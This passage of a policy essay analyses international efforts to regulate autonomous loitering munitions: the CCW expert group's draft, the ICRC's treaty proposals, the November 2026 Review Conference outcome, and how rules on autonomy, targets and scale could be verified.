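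Forbidding updates would not solve this, because the enemy may repaint its guns and make the old software less reliable. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS calls for a new review when a modification has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. But the size of a change does not show whether its impact is significant, since a few hundred new training images might matter more than a complete redesign of the operator's screen. Armies would therefore need a quick standard test for every version, and a full review whenever the results changed.

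Learning during a mission is even harder, because the weapon attacks again before anyone can examine what its software has learned. Under the same draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. That would stop the munition from adding lorries to its target list, but might not prevent gradual changes in what the software recognises as a gun, because the parameter "self-propelled gun" would stay the same.

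Lawyers may also have less time for these reviews, which states carry out during procurement. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists among the side events at the Geneva talks, examines how states are changing procurement to adopt military AI faster.

### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, with human judgement and control, and with limits on the area, duration and number of attacks.

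The ban on targeting people would cover any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. It would not cover the loitering munition, because a gun triggers it, even though the gun's crew may die. It would cover a munition that searched for soldiers standing around a gun. Software that detected people in order to hold fire would presumably remain legal, since their presence would prevent an attack.

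The ICRC supports this ban for practical as well as ethical reasons. It doubts that weapons that target people could be used in realistic combat without a significant risk of breaking the law, because they might kill civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces might also adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them. Better recognition software would weaken the first reason, but it would also make the weapons more useful to a murderer.

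Most of the limits restrict the objective. The officer enters the target type, the area and the time limit before launch, and could do so even if an operator had to approve the strike. People who believe the objective matters most could accept nearly all of these limits. The demand for predictability concerns whether the weapon will pursue its objective as intended, which depends on the mission as well as the software.

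Autonomy still determines which weapons the limits apply to. A soldier who steers a drone by its camera may lawfully attack enemy soldiers in a trench, but the ICRC would forbid an autonomous weapon from selecting the same soldiers. Its proposal therefore regulates autonomy and the objective together, by allowing autonomous weapons to pursue only certain objectives. This makes sense if nobody can yet show that the software recognises surrender, though someone who thinks that a good enough trained policy makes autonomy harmless will regard it as arbitrary.

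Limits on scale also protect civilians when testing has failed. If 1,000 munitions share a fault but the army may launch only 50 before someone checks the results, the fault can cause at most 50 wrong strikes. The limit would put an army facing hundreds of guns at a disadvantage, because it would have to attack them in batches.

### The expert group's text

In September the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report to diplomats preparing for the Review Conference, the convention's periodic meeting of all its parties. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements cover the definition, prohibitions under the law of war, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. The table classifies the main provisions of the December 2025 draft.

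| Provision | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|
| No use of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Restates existing law |
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Objective, and evidence about behaviour |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Objective |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Autonomy in setting the objective |
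| A person must assess the legal obligations, within a chain of command | Human role |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-deactivation | Human role, or a built-in limit on the mission |
| Legal reviews, realistic testing and training | Evidence |

The provisions on human control were still in the draft on 1 September, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep them. None of them requires a person to approve each strike. They could hardly do so, since that would forbid the use of the ability that defines these weapons.

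States instead speak of "context-appropriate" judgement and control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that, in an earlier consultation, the chair asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can exercise control beforehand. The limits on targets, area and duration are one way to do so. Turkey put on record that the text should not require constant direct human control. Even the deactivation rule, as worded in December, would let a munition carry a two-hour self-destruct timer instead of a radio link to an operator.

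The references to people still matter. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued in September that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's actions would amount to a war crime. An officer who approved the target type and the area is easier to hold responsible than one who only switched the weapon on.

The text became weaker in its last months. Earlier drafts had restricted the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, a limit the ICRC wants to restore. On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph that, in its December version, told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties (debate transcript, United Nations, *Group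 of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers. Their concern is reasonable, because a rule against making or selling an unlawful weapon can take effect before the weapon harms anyone.

How much the remaining text adds to existing law is also disputed. Turkey said that it creates no new obligations and that "must" only reflects duties each state already has. The ICRC wanted its extra provisions partly so that the text would do more than restate the law of war. The detail still has some value, because existing law requires the officer to take feasible precautions, while the text at least identifies the choices that matter, such as the number of attacks and the length of the search. However, it sets no limit on the size of the box.

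### The November 2026 Review Conference

The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The convention's 128 parties gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's president told reporters that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" a text instead (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

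The parties decide by consensus, which gave the main opponents of a treaty great influence. The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. In September it had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that the weapons could greatly help compliance with the law of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

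Russia's argument resembles the case that the objective matters more than autonomy. If the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, a munition used within the law needs no special rule. This is correct but incomplete, because the officer still needs to know how to apply the law to a munition that searches 100 square kilometres unsupervised for two hours. A more specific text could explain that, and settle when such an attack legally begins, without prohibiting anything that is now legal.

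European states were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in leading the push for a binding protocol. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion alone would solve nothing. Britain praised the expert group's report but asked only for a new mandate that could command broad support. France had stressed during the September talks that the text was not a treaty, though it was willing to accept the text as it stood. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward".

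Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text. The two counts measure different positions, so they do not show that support grew. The coalition called the November mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

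The delay may matter less than the consensus rule. If the rule still applies in 2028, the United States or Russia could again block a binding text. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that accepted it, so supporters may have to choose between weak rules that the major military powers accept and stronger rules that those powers ignore. In August the coalition pointed out that states can make a formal proposal under the convention if they cannot agree on a mandate by consensus.

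### Which rules anyone can verify

Loitering munitions are harder to police than banned landmines. An inspector who finds a banned landmine can watch soldiers destroy it, but the same airframe, camera and radio can serve both a lawful loitering munition and an unlawful one. A software setting may determine whether the munition waits for an operator's approval before attacking, and a technician can replace the file of target profiles in minutes.

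Suppose an army has 1,000 munitions and has illegally altered 100 of them. Inspectors who examine 20 at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one altered munition, if they can recognise the change. But if the army alters the munitions after the inspectors leave, they will not find any. This is true both of a rule requiring human approval and of a rule allowing the munition to attack only guns, so limits on autonomy are not clearly easier or harder to inspect than limits on the objective.

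The rules differ more in what outsiders can observe during a war.

| Rule | What an outsider might observe | How an army could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each strike | Whether strikes continue when jamming cuts the radio link | Removing the approval step, or approving everything |
| The munition attacks only guns | What it hits | Loading a different target profile, then blaming an error |
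| The munition searches a limited area for a limited time | Its fuel or battery, and where it lands | Launching many munitions one after another |
| The army launches a limited number | Factories, launchers and the number of strikes | Hiding part of its stock |
| The army tests and reviews the weapon first | Published procedures, and records if the state allows an audit | Changing the software after the review |

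Jamming gives useful but uncertain evidence of whether a weapon acted autonomously. If a munition strikes after losing its link, nobody approved the attack at that moment, but an operator may have picked the target before the link failed. A strike on a bus is also uncertain evidence, because it could result from an unlawful target profile, a recognition error or a deliberate order.

Physical limits are easier to check than software limits. A munition with a battery that lasts 20 minutes cannot search for two hours, whatever its software does. A treaty could restrict the endurance or number of certain munitions, and a technician could not remove those limits with a software update. But the restrictions would also affect munitions whose operators approve every strike, so states that want large numbers of ordinary drones would probably resist them.

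Software can be easier to audit if the state cooperates. Testers could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Auditors could then compare it with the fingerprint of the software in the munitions. They would not have to see the source code or the training data, which matters because Turkey insisted in September that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share either. However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the software is the version that passed the tests, not that the tests were good. The munition's owner could also build hardware that reports a false fingerprint, so auditors would need to examine the hardware.

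Enemies at war are unlikely to give each other that access. The December draft relies on voluntary exchanges about legal reviews and on each state's internal investigations rather than requiring such access. A state's own auditors, courts and legislature would therefore do most of the verification. The American requirement to report deployments and waivers to Congress is a modest example, though Congress would depend on the Pentagon for the facts.

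Records of the objective may be especially useful for these domestic checks. The mission file changes with every launch, so an army would have to save and sign each version, much as Blycha and colleagues propose for their machine-readable orders. If the munition hit a bus, investigators could then determine whether the officer had drawn a box around a busy road, someone had loaded the wrong target profile, or the software had exceeded its limits. They could learn from a record of approvals who accepted the target and how long that person took, but not what the person understood about it.
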